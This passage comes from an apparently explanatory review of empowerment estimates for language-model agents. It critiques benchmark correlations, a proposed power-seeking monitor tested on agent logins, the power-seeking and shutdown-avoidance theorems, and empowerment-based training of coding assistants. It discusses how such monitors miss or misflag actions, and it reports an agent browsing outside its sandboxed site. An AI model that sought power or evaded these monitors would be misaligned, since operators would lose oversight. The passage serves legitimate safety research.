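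J also differs from task success. In Song and colleagues' version, each step adds a bonus of −(1/β) log π, where π is the probability of the chosen action, so unlikely actions earn more. With β = 1, an agent that picks at random among five actions receives 1.61 per step from the bonus alone. Part of the guaranteed minimum can therefore come from varied behaviour instead of completed tasks.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would only set a minimum for each agent's average reward. Suppose empowerment guarantees one agent an average reward of at least 0.4 and another at least 0.2. The first could earn 0.5 and the second 0.9 without contradicting the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that empowerment and reward correlate across agents, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

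### The games

The Tower of Hanoi and Gridworld fit the theorem's assumptions much better than a website does. In the Tower of Hanoi, the random goals cover every arrangement of the disks, and the agent can always reach any of them. Gridworld fits less well because its goals never include the positions of the boxes, though these are also part of the state. In both games, completing the task means reaching a particular state, so an agent that is good at reaching chosen states should also succeed.

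Song and colleagues recorded 1,600 trajectories in a 4-by-4 Gridworld with six movable boxes and 800 in the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. They varied the agent's prompt, its memory and the model behind it, and compared empowerment with mean discounted reward.

Step-by-step reasoning had the largest effect. The standard prompt includes an instruction to reason before choosing an action. When Song and colleagues removed that instruction, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In their conference summary, they suggest this is because a limited agent "gets stuck repeating the same actions." An agent that keeps walking into the same wall scores close to zero because its actions are predictable and change nothing.

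In the Tower of Hanoi, more memory also improved performance and raised empowerment, from about 0.3 bits with no memory to about 0.4 bits when the agent remembered its three previous steps. Without memory, an agent sees only the current state and can move a disk back and forth without noticing.

GPT-4o had higher empowerment and reward than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet scored higher on both than the smaller Claude Haiku. Closed models generally had higher empowerment than open ones. Empowerment rose clearly with size within the Qwen2.5 family, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but not within the Gemma or Llama families. These exceptions alone are not evidence against the measure, since a larger model that plays no better shouldn't get a higher score.

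Reward and relative empowerment also fell together in the harder versions of the games. The extra boxes cut the free squares around the agent from 11 to 8, and the extra disks raised the number of possible disk arrangements from 27 to 243. Song and colleagues conjecture that people who understand the rules would lose less of their influence than the models did.

Empowerment correlated strongly with discounted reward across the changes to the prompt, memory and model. This is good evidence that the measure can separate agents that barely function from agents that play competently. It is weaker evidence that the measure can rank agents of similar ability. For example, removing step-by-step reasoning nearly disabled the Gridworld agent, and a much cruder measure might also have detected that.

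### Four websites

The WebArena experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. The sites were GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code; a copy of the forum Reddit; an online shop; and Shopping Admin, the pages where staff manage a shop. The three OpenAI models each made between 105 and 187 scored runs per site. Song and colleagues give these results for them, with empowerment averaged over three training runs of the estimator:

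| Site | Model | Successes / runs | Success rate | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 20 / 180 | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.417 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 26 / 180 | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.508 |
| GitLab | o3 | 22 / 181 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.383 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 5 / 106 | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.421 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 15 / 106 | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.710 |
| Reddit | o3 | 18 / 105 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.387 |
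| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 17 / 182 | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.356 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 27 / 182 | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.455 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 31 / 182 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.362 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 29 / 187 | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.496 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 24 / 187 | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.688 |
| Shopping | o3 | 28 / 187 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.553 |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin. They label the statistic "Rs", the usual symbol for Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how each measure ranks the agents. Neither 0.83 nor 0.94 is a possible Spearman correlation for three or four models without ties. With three models, the only possible values are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and with four, the possible values are 0.2 apart.

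The figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line. The correlation calculated from the three OpenAI models' scores is 0.94 on GitLab, 0.86 on Reddit and 0.83 on Shopping Admin. The first version of the paper included only these three models, so each reported correlation is based on three points.

Three points can easily show a high correlation by chance. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, about one set of three points in five has a correlation of 0.83 or more, and about one in nine has a correlation of 0.94 or more. The three sites also aren't independent tests, because the same models were tested on each. The high correlations all reflect GPT-4o having the highest empowerment and the highest discounted reward on each of these sites.

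The order of the other two models is less certain. On Shopping Admin, their averages differed by only 0.006 bits, but the three training runs on o3's logs gave estimates from 0.328 to 0.421 bits. This variation comes from the estimator alone, and another sample of tasks would add more.

On the fourth site, Shopping, the relationship was flat, with a Pearson correlation of about −0.11. Song and colleagues suggest that success there depends on reasoning about prices rather than on gaining more influence over the site, and they note in support that empowerment on Shopping was already fairly high. A simpler explanation is that the three models performed too similarly for any measure to show much of a correlation. Each had between 24 and 29 successes, and their discounted rewards lay between 0.059 and 0.070.

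Song and colleagues also pooled all four models and all four sites, which gives 16 points, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.39. Even if the points were independent, a correlation would need to reach about 0.50 to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Qwen is probably not the main reason for the weak result, because the 12 points for the OpenAI models give only 0.43. (The later version of the paper, which added Qwen, used a larger encoder for web pages, so its estimates may differ somewhat from those in the table.)

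Differences between the sites weaken the pooled correlation. GPT-4o-mini on Shopping had the highest discounted reward of the 12 combinations but only a middling 0.50 bits of empowerment. GPT-4o on Reddit had the most empowerment, at 0.71 bits, but six combinations had a higher reward. Sites offer different numbers of links and forms, and the estimator's errors may also vary from site to site. Comparing agents on the same site avoids both problems, but they remain for anyone who wants a general scale of ability on which 0.5 bits means the same thing everywhere. The claim in the conference summary that empowerment "reliably predicts how well agents perform" is stronger than these results support.

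The agents in these experiments received goals in every run, although the same summary also describes the method as requiring no predefined tasks or goals. The method removes the need to mark the results, but someone or something still has to supply varied tasks.

### Fast success and eventual success

Discounted reward gives less credit for a success that took more steps. If each step reduced the remaining credit by 5%, for example, a success after 14 steps would count for 0.49 and a success after 20 steps for 0.36. Discounting has a large effect on the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

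On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106. On Shopping Admin, o3 completed 31 of 182 and GPT-4o completed 27. But o3's estimated empowerment was lower than GPT-4o's on both sites, and on Reddit o3 had the highest success rate of the three models and the lowest estimate. The discount put GPT-4o ahead because o3's successful runs were longer, averaging 19.7 steps against 13.6 on Reddit and 20.9 against 15.2 on Shopping Admin.

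If plain success rates replace discounted reward, most of the agreement disappears. For the three OpenAI models, the Pearson correlation with empowerment changes as follows:

| Site | With discounted reward | With success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

The −0.99 correlation on Shopping comes from a range of only five successes. o3's leads on Reddit and Shopping Admin are also small enough to be due to chance. On Reddit, it led by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. These figures do not establish which model was better at finishing tasks, but they do show that the strong correlations on two of the three sites depend on penalizing slow success.

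Empowerment agrees better with the discounted measure, plausibly because both fall when an agent takes steps that change little, such as scrolling through a page twice or going back to check a result. These steps lower effective empowerment, which is an average over steps, and they also delay the agent in reaching its goal. The agreement may therefore reflect efficiency more than ability. This is useful for someone who pays for an agent by the step, but the success rate is a better measure of whether an agent can do a task at all.

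Average speed doesn't explain every result. On GitLab, o3's successful runs averaged 15.4 steps and GPT-4o's averaged 18.3, but o3 earned less discounted reward per success, 0.29 against 0.43. An uneven mix of run lengths could produce this, because a few very quick successes raise the average reward a lot, while a few very long ones raise the average length but barely lower the average reward.

### Runs that left the website

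Qwen2.5-32B was an outlier on Reddit. It left the simulated forum for an outside address in 43 of its 106 runs (41%), more than twice the rate of any other model. These runs included 130 visits to the real Reddit, 41 to Reddit's help site and 49 to blank pages. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" but attribute it to the model confusing the copy with the real site. The destinations fit that explanation, since an agent trying to escape its test environment would have little reason to visit Reddit's help pages.

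When an agent leaves the simulated site, its empowerment can be high while its reward is low. Typing an outside address changes every page that follows, so the action is highly informative about the agent's future observations. But the agent can't complete a task on the simulated forum while it is browsing the real one. If the agent left from the same page 41% of the time, the choice between leaving and staying could carry up to 0.97 bits. The average over a whole run would be much lower, because most steps involve no such choice.

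An evaluator could exclude these runs, but would first need to know that the task was confined to the simulated site. In another task, visiting an outside website might be correct. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from the logs alone, so a measure without goals can't fully replace an understanding of the task.

### Customer service and invalid calls

Song and colleagues also used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer and calls software tools to look up or change records. They tested three models in both an airline and a retail setting. In the airline setting, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, but in the retail setting, it fell with model size. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, which raised their empowerment estimates, and the models' success rates were so low that there was little performance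 to predict.

The retail result follows from estimating influence through text. Suppose an agent calls one of four nonexistent tools at each step, all equally likely, and the error message repeats the tool's name. The customer's records never change, but each message identifies the call that caused it, so each call carries 2 bits of information about the next observation. A competent agent that always begins by looking up the customer's order scores 0 for that step, because its action is predictable.

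Error messages on τ-bench are new text, so the estimator can count them as consequences of the agent's actions. Illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi did not cause this problem, because the next observation describes the same arrangement of disks. An evaluator might avoid the problem by using the underlying records as the outcome instead of the tools' replies, but would need access to the records and would have to decide which parts matter.

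This failure also shows that weak agents don't always get stuck repeating themselves. Agents that repeat themselves get low empowerment scores, but others fail in many different ways, and that variety can raise their scores even though it isn't control.

### Simple measures of variety

If empowerment only measured variety, much simpler statistics would do the same job. Song and colleagues compared it with five of them. Visitation entropy is high when an agent spreads its visits evenly over many states, and action entropy is high when it spreads its choices over many actions. State coverage measures how much of the environment the agent visits, and the unique-state ratio measures how many of its steps reach different states. The fifth is simply the length of the trajectory. These are the pooled Spearman correlations with performance:

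| Measure | τ-bench (6 points) | WebArena (16 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Trajectory length | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Empowerment had the highest correlation with performance on both benchmarks. The results for visitation and action entropy are consistent with the idea that variety without control is a poor guide to ability. On τ-bench, agents with more varied behaviour tended to do worse, which fits with the invalid calls.

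However, a strong negative correlation is also useful for prediction, which reduces empowerment's advantage. On WebArena, a low unique-state ratio predicted good performance almost as well as high empowerment did, and on τ-bench, low visitation entropy did exactly as well. The correlations for the two entropies and the unique-state ratio changed sign between the benchmarks, while empowerment's was positive on both. State coverage and trajectory length also kept the same sign, but had almost no correlation with performance on WebArena. An evaluator who faces a new environment doesn't know in advance whether more variety is a good or a bad sign, so empowerment's consistency would be valuable if it held elsewhere, but two benchmarks are not enough to establish that it does.

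The 0.71 on τ-bench is particularly weak evidence. With six points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction occurs by chance about 14% of the time. The figure also combines two settings in which empowerment behaved in opposite ways. If empowerment ranked the airline agents perfectly and the retail agents in exactly the reverse order, the pooled correlation would still be 0.77 if every airline agent had more empowerment and more reward than every retail agent. Song and colleagues call the pooled values descriptive for this reason.

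### The age of the tested models

Song and colleagues' web experiments used models released between May 2024 and April 2025. The models in the games were no newer, and some, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, date from 2023. Their age matters because the relationship between empowerment and success may change as agents improve. In the web experiments, the three OpenAI models succeeded in only 262 of 1,965 runs (13%).

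Agents at that level often have trouble navigating a site, and empowerment is good at detecting this kind of failure. Agents that complete most tasks might differ in other ways, such as whether they read a price correctly or change the right customer's account. These differences affect the reward but may not affect empowerment, because changing the wrong account influences later states as much as changing the right one. Better agents might also take more steps to check their work, which would lower their average empowerment while raising their success rate. The correlation could therefore be weaker among current models even if the estimator worked perfectly.

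## Using empowerment as a warning sign of growing power

Empowerment scores for individual actions could help an operator supervise agents, even if average empowerment is a poor way to rank them. Song and colleagues propose using these scores to watch for growing power. The operator would score every action in an agent's logs and examine the highest-scoring ones, instead of relying on a list of suspicious actions. The evidence comes from one experiment, in which an agent had to log in to a website.

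### What an action's score measures

EELMA gives an action a high score if the states that follow it are much more likely after that action than under the agent's usual behaviour. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent has gained control.

Suppose an agent on a settings page clicks "log out" one time in ten, and the click leads to pages that the agent reaches in no other way. Each of those pages is ten times as likely after the click as before it, so the click can score up to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even though the agent has just lost access to almost everything. A dangerous habit can also score close to zero. If another agent uses a stolen password 99% of the time when it reaches a login page, using the password scores at most log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits, because the agent nearly always does this.

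A more direct measure of growing power would be the empowerment of the state after an action minus the empowerment of the state before it. Logging out would then have a negative score. EELMA can estimate empowerment for each state, but Song and colleagues tested the login using action scores.

### The login experiment

WebArena normally logs the agent in to its Shopping Admin site automatically. Song and colleagues removed this automatic login, so the agent had to find a page with usernames and passwords, go to the login form and type the right ones before it could work on any of the site's 182 tasks. WebArena gives no reward for logging in.

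GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs (75%) when its prompt included its own response from the previous step. Without this memory, it failed in all 20 runs. The credentials and the login form are on different pages, so an agent that sees only the current page no longer has the password when it reaches the form. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs, even with the memory.

Song and colleagues then compared the scores for valid and invalid entries in the GPT-4o runs. When they first averaged the entries within each run, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. These are the averages over individual entries, in bits:

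| Entry | Valid: number | Valid: average | Invalid: number | Invalid: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 458 | 0.448 | 22 | 0.170 |
| Password | 244 | 0.210 | 265 | −0.152 |
| Both | 702 | 0.365 | 287 | −0.127 |

The gap was statistically significant for passwords (p < 0.001) but not for usernames (p = 0.32). With only 22 invalid usernames, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The test also treated all 989 entries as independent, although they came from at most 182 runs, so the p-value for passwords is probably too low.

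Part of the password gap is probably estimation error, since the negative score for invalid passwords is likely at least 0.15 bits too low. If the error affects only the invalid entries, the real gap is at most about 0.21 bits instead of 0.36.

Valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, although a username alone doesn't give access. Song and colleagues suggest that the password is the more critical entry. The gap between valid and invalid entries was larger for passwords, which fits this suggestion, but the higher score for valid usernames does not.

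The order of typing could explain the difference. Suppose an agent at the login form has a 40% chance of logging in, which rises to 80% after it types a valid username and to 100% after it types a valid password. If the score counts only whether the agent logs in, the username scores 0.48 bits and the password 0.32, because the username has already made a login likely. An operator might welcome the earlier alarm but couldn't use a high score to identify the step that grants access. The agent also typed 244 valid passwords but logged in on only 137 runs, so many of those passwords were repeats or didn't lead to a login, which could have lowered their average score.

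### Access and permission

Song and colleagues present the experiment as a case study of power-seeking and say the credentials are on a "hidden page". However, their standard WebArena prompt gives the agent the address of a page with credentials for various sites. In the login test, as they describe it, the agent goes to the same page, and they mention no change to the prompt. The agent therefore probably knew from the start where the credentials were and had permission to use them. The experiment shows that valid logins score higher than failed ones, but it doesn't test whether EELMA can detect when an agent acts without permission.

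A stolen password opens the same pages as one the operator provided, so a real breach might receive the same empowerment score as authorized access. To distinguish them, a monitor would need information about what the operator had allowed.

A monitor would also have a harder task than telling valid entries from invalid ones, because it would have to pick out a login from everything else in the logs. On the ordinary Shopping Admin site, GPT-4o averaged 0.455 bits over all its actions, slightly more than the average for valid usernames and more than twice the average for valid passwords. This comparison is rough because the estimator's errors may differ between the two versions of the site. But if it is approximately right, a threshold low enough to catch a typical valid password would probably also flag a large share of routine actions.

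Song and colleagues don't report how many other actions scored as high as the logins, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Even a low rate could be a problem, because real gains in access are likely to be rare. If one action in 1,000 produces a real gain, a monitor that catches 90% of these actions and flags 5% of the others would raise about 55 false alarms for each correct one.

The experiment also covers only one site and one successful agent setup, since the other two setups never logged in. Because Song and colleagues chose in advance to examine logins, they did not test whether EELMA can find dangers that nobody listed. A simple rule that flags every login would have worked here. A better test would rank all the actions in the logs by score and ask reviewers who can't see the scores which actions mattered.

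### Having, gaining and seeking power

An agent has power if it could do a great deal from its current position, whether or not it does. Potential empowerment is one way to measure this. An agent gains power when it moves to a position from which it could do more, and it seeks power when it acts in order to gain it.

An agent can gain power without seeking it, for example when an operator gives it administrator rights. An agent that tries fifty wrong passwords may be seeking power without gaining any. EELMA would probably give these attempts low scores, as it did for invalid passwords in the login experiment, but a security team would treat the failed logins as a warning.

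Song and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with high empowerment is not necessarily seeking power. In their experiment, GPT-4o needed to log in to do its tasks. To look for power-seeking, a tester could set tasks that don't require a login, leave the credentials within reach, and see how often the agent logs in anyway. If it did so under many unrelated goals, that would be better evidence of power-seeking than a high empowerment score.

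The paper doesn't test empowerment as a warning sign of growing power. In one appendix paragraph on power-seeking, it suggests EELMA as a preliminary screening tool but reports no new results. The original MATS plan also included a later phase to study power-seeking in language-model agents and then train them to seek less power.

### The power-seeking theorems

Much of the worry about power-seeking comes from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so that capable agents will tend to seek it whatever they want. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this idea. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

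POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

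The theorems compare actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose the futures available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, made up of different states. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour going right as favour going left. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns every arrangement that favours left into one that favours right. A related result implies that agents that maximize their long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is shut down can only stay in one state.

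These results apply to optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking if it leads to states with more POWER than an alternative does, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. Their definition therefore describes gaining power more than seeking it. They also give cases where POWER matches intuition and information-theoretic empowerment does not, so a theorem about POWER need not hold for EELMA's scores.

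Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that their sense of "power" cannot support a conclusion about catastrophe. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. Being well placed helps an agent that wants to save the whales as well as one that wants to rule the world, so the theorems are equally compatible with both.

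Thorstad adds that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money helps people achieve many of their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. Another objection is that training does not choose an agent's goals by shuffling rewards among outcomes, so the fact that most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of what a trained agent will want. Counting arrangements this way would also imply that agents tend to retire to a harmless virtual world if it contained enough states, even if they could only do something trivial there, such as counting sheep.

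The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of the argument in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney avoids many of the theorems' special assumptions by considering any finite series of choices and chance events, and any ranking of the final outcomes. Power is still useful for most goals in this setting. However, Tarsney concedes that this result may be of little help in predicting behaviour, because without knowing an agent's goals, it is often impossible to say which of two options gives it more power. For example, access to a shop's payments may be more useful than access to its customer records for one goal and less useful for another.

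The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would achieve its goals, whatever they were, at least as well as it would with fewer options.

In his reply, Tarsney makes a good case that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but this doesn't show what trained agents will do. He models uncertainty about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, and Thorstad doubts that trained agents' goals resemble random draws. A small gain, such as one extra login, is therefore weak evidence of power-seeking unless the operator knows the agent's task, but an attempt to take over a whole system would be concerning under almost any goal.

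### What a monitor would still need

To interpret a score, an operator would need a baseline from normal, authorized work on the same system, since an assistant that manages a shop might log in as an administrator every morning. This baseline would go out of date as the live websites a monitor faces in real use changed unpredictably, a problem *WebArena* (2023) avoids by using standalone sites. A new model or prompt could also change the agent's habits, which are the reference for every action score.

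The operator would then need to choose a threshold. Browsing outside the intended site and making invalid tool calls can both raise scores even when the agent gains no useful control, so the operator would need to test the threshold on several sites and agents, using logs in which someone had marked the real gains in access. Marking the logs would require some of the manual work the method was supposed to avoid, although the marked examples would not have to cover every danger.

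Another problem is that EELMA scores an action using observations from later in the same run, which don't exist yet when the agent acts. Song and colleagues suggest using it to track agents during deployment, but they don't test this. A monitor could score an action before it took effect by using later observations from old runs as possible futures. It would weight each stored observation in proportion to exp f(s, a, s*), so that the most likely futures counted most, and take the weighted average of f − g. However, the old runs might contain nothing like the true future. If an agent opened a control panel that had never appeared in the logs, the score would depend on the wrong futures when the operator most needed a reliable alarm.

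Influence through people is even harder to measure. Song and colleagues note that empowerment does not capture indirect power, such as influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. For example, an agent might persuade an employee to change the access rules, and the result might never appear in the logs. Song and colleagues also point out that more options do not always mean more power, since one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

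Until someone has tested these pieces, operators worried about particular assets, such as payments or access rules, would do better to monitor those assets directly. They could then use empowerment scores to help decide which of the remaining logs a person should read first.

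## Training an assistant to raise a person's empowerment

Developers can also calculate empowerment for the person an agent works for, and train the agent to increase it. This might be useful for coding assistants, which read the code in a programmer's editor and suggest what comes next. Ellis and colleagues describe a familiar problem in which the assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it and then has to fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. An assistant that asked about every unclear point would avoid the mistake but keep interrupting the programmer. Imitating expert code more closely wouldn't help much either, because realistic code can still solve a different task from the one the programmer has in mind.

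Near misses of this kind are common. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, analysed 3 million real interactions with code completion. In 61% of cases, programmers either edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar. Many suggestions were therefore mostly right and went wrong at only a few tokens. (Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model writes one at a time.)

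An assistant with an empowerment objective is trained using only the person's actions and what follows them, so it neither guesses the person's goal nor asks about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea, which predates language-model agents, to Salge and Polani. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested three rules to replace Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which was that robots should keep people's empowerment high.

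If the objective is effective empowerment, the person's goal still matters indirectly, because the assistant is not rewarded for providing options that the person never uses.

### Learning a reward from people's actions

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains assistants with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A person and an assistant share an environment, such as a grid with movable blocks, and both act at every step. Myers and colleagues train three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a vector:

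- φ(s, a_R, a_H) takes the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) takes the state and the assistant's action, but not the person's.
- ψ(s*) takes a later state.

As in EELMA, InfoNCE trains the networks. The assistant's reward is the score that includes the person's action minus the score that leaves it out:

r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)] · ψ(s*).

Suppose a person in a corridor tries to walk right half the time and turns back half the time. If a block stands just to the right, the person can't move that way. Once the assistant has moved the block, walking right leads to cells the person couldn't reach before. If those cells are twice as likely after a step to the right as they were before it, the assistant receives a reward of 1 bit for that step.

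Training repeats three steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together for one run, and the method stores the record.
2. The three networks learn from the stored runs.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's policy to collect more reward over a whole run.

The cycle then repeats with the new policy. The networks have to keep learning because the person's actions have different consequences when the assistant behaves differently.

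The assistant has to maximize reward over the whole run because helping often takes several moves. When Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize only the reward for the current step, it did far worse than one trained with a discount factor of 0.9. The assistant also did worse when they left its action out of the networks' inputs, especially on grids with many blocks. Myers and colleagues suggest that including the action makes the estimate less noisy.

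InfoNCE leaves unknown terms in both scores, as it does in EELMA, but they should matter less here. ESR runs the multiple-choice test in both directions, picking the right later state for a situation and the right situation for a later state. A term that varied between situations would make the second test less accurate, so with ideal training the only unknown term left in each score is a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, if the assistant can't change how long runs last.

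### Results in games

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the block-moving grid that Du and colleagues had designed, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With 2 blocks, ESR eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR earned much more reward than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The harder test was the cooking game Overcooked, where a policy trained to copy recorded play stood in for the person. The average rewards were:

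| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The random assistant is the most informative comparison because the other two methods hardly improved on it anywhere and did much worse than it in Cramped Room. An assistant in the wrong place can probably do a lot of harm in a kitchen with one narrow passage.

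In one Coordination Ring run, the ESR assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. A different pot was nearly full, and filling it might have produced a meal sooner. One would expect an assistant rewarded for making the person's actions matter to build on them in this way.

ESR would be hard to use with real programmers. Its assistant learns by trial and error, so people would have to work with a half-trained assistant for many runs, and the method would have to record all their actions. Ellis and colleagues avoided both requirements by training their assistant on finished text.

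### Empower: completing only the predictable part

Empower turns a finished document into a training example in five steps:

1. Cut the document at a random point. The assistant will see only the text before the cut.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of each token after the cut, given everything before it.
3. Convert each probability p into a cost of −log₂ p bits, and add up the costs from the cut onwards.
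4. Keep the longest continuation whose total cost is below a threshold, η (eta).
5. Fine-tune the assistant to output exactly that continuation.

In symbols, the number of tokens to keep is

i* = max { i : −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η },

where π̂ is the language model that supplies the probabilities.

Suppose a program contains the line "for i in range(n):" and the cut falls after "for i". The language model might give these probabilities:

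| Next token | Probability | Cost (bits) | Total cost (bits) | Probability of the whole continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 98% |
| range | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 93% |
| ( | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 84% |
| n | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 50% |

With η = 0.32, the training example stops after the bracket, and the programmer decides where the loop begins and ends. With η = 4, the example includes "n" and continues until the following tokens add another 3.01 bits. If the first token alone exceeds η, there is no continuation to suggest.

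In their main experiments, Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, wrote the solutions, although they describe the method as learning from human-written text. They didn't check whether the solutions passed the tests. They used the untrained version of each assistant as π̂.

They also gave π̂ only the code so far, deliberately leaving out the problem statement. With the statement, π̂ could have predicted choices that follow from it, such as sorting the input first. Empower would then have treated those choices as routine text and trained the assistant to make them for the programmer.

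### From empowerment to entropy

Empower's formula contains no empowerment term. The connection comes from an upper bound. Let X be the next token the person writes, Y the future text and s the text so far. The person's effective empowerment at that moment is

I(X ; Y | s) = H(X | s) − H(X | Y, s) ≤ H(X | s).

The inequality holds because the uncertainty it drops, H(X | Y, s), can't be negative. So a person's next token can't carry more information about the future than the token's own entropy. If everyone would write the same token, the person loses no influence when the assistant writes it instead.

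Calculating the entropy exactly would require the probability of every token this person might write. Ellis and colleagues instead estimate it from the one token that appears in the document, using the negative base-2 logarithm of that token's probability. The estimate is correct on average if the model's probabilities are right. Suppose the next token is "n" 60% of the time and "1" (for a loop that starts at 1) 40% of the time. The estimates are 0.74 and 1.32 bits, and their weighted average is 0.97 bits, which is the entropy.

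The bits for each token add up, so η limits how many bits' worth of the person's choices the assistant takes over in one suggestion.

The derivation also sets the discount factor γ to 0. This removes all but the first term from Myers and colleagues' sum over a run, so the person's influence at later steps doesn't count. Y stays in the definition, but the bound drops the only term that depends on it. The calculation therefore can't distinguish a token that shapes the rest of the program from one that affects nothing.

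Keeping the dropped term, H(X | Y, s), wouldn't help if Y is the whole document. In Ellis and colleagues' formal model, the state is the program's text, and people can add to it but not delete from it. Anything a person types is still there later, so the term is zero and the person's empowerment equals the entropy. Under this definition, typing any unpredictable token counts as influence just because the token stays in the file.

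### How safe is a low cost?

The strongest part of the argument for Empower is that the assistant takes little influence from the person by writing their next token if that token really has low entropy. This holds for any choice of Y, whether it is the rest of the text, the program's output or the programmer's career.

However, low surprisal under π̂ doesn't always mean low entropy. Suppose π̂ gives "range" a probability of 98% after "for i in", but some programmers write "range" there only 70% of the time and "enumerate" the other 30%. Their choice has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Yet when one of them writes "range", its surprisal under π̂ is only 0.03 bits, so Empower treats it as routine.

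Averaging over everything these programmers write would reveal the error, because each "enumerate" would have a surprisal (negative log probability under the model) of at least 5.6 bits. In general, a mismatched model makes the average surprisal too high. But Empower keeps the continuations with low surprisal instead of averaging over all of them at a given point, which favours cases where the person did what the model expected. The assistant would learn to suggest "range" most of the time, and the programmers who wanted "enumerate" would have to reject it.

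For a continuation to be used as training text, its overall probability must exceed 2^(−η), which is 80% for η = 0.32 and only 6.25% for η = 4. These thresholds require much less confidence than the conference summary by Ellis and colleagues implies when it describes the training text as text the assistant "is confident every human would write". The probabilities are also one language model's estimates for code written by another, so they may not carry over to people. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real-world code, which often differs in style from competition problems, may need a better estimator.

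### Decisions and variable names

Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to stop when the programmer has an important decision to make. Stopping at high-entropy tokens doesn't guarantee this. A programmer who needs a running total might call it "total" 60% of the time and "count" otherwise. Empower gives this choice as much weight as the choice between "n" and "1" in the loop, even though the variable's name doesn't change what the program does.

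A variable's name also reappears every time the program uses the variable, so the name carries information about the later text even if Y leaves out the token itself. Solving this would require changing the outcome from the program's text to its behaviour, rather than tightening the bound.

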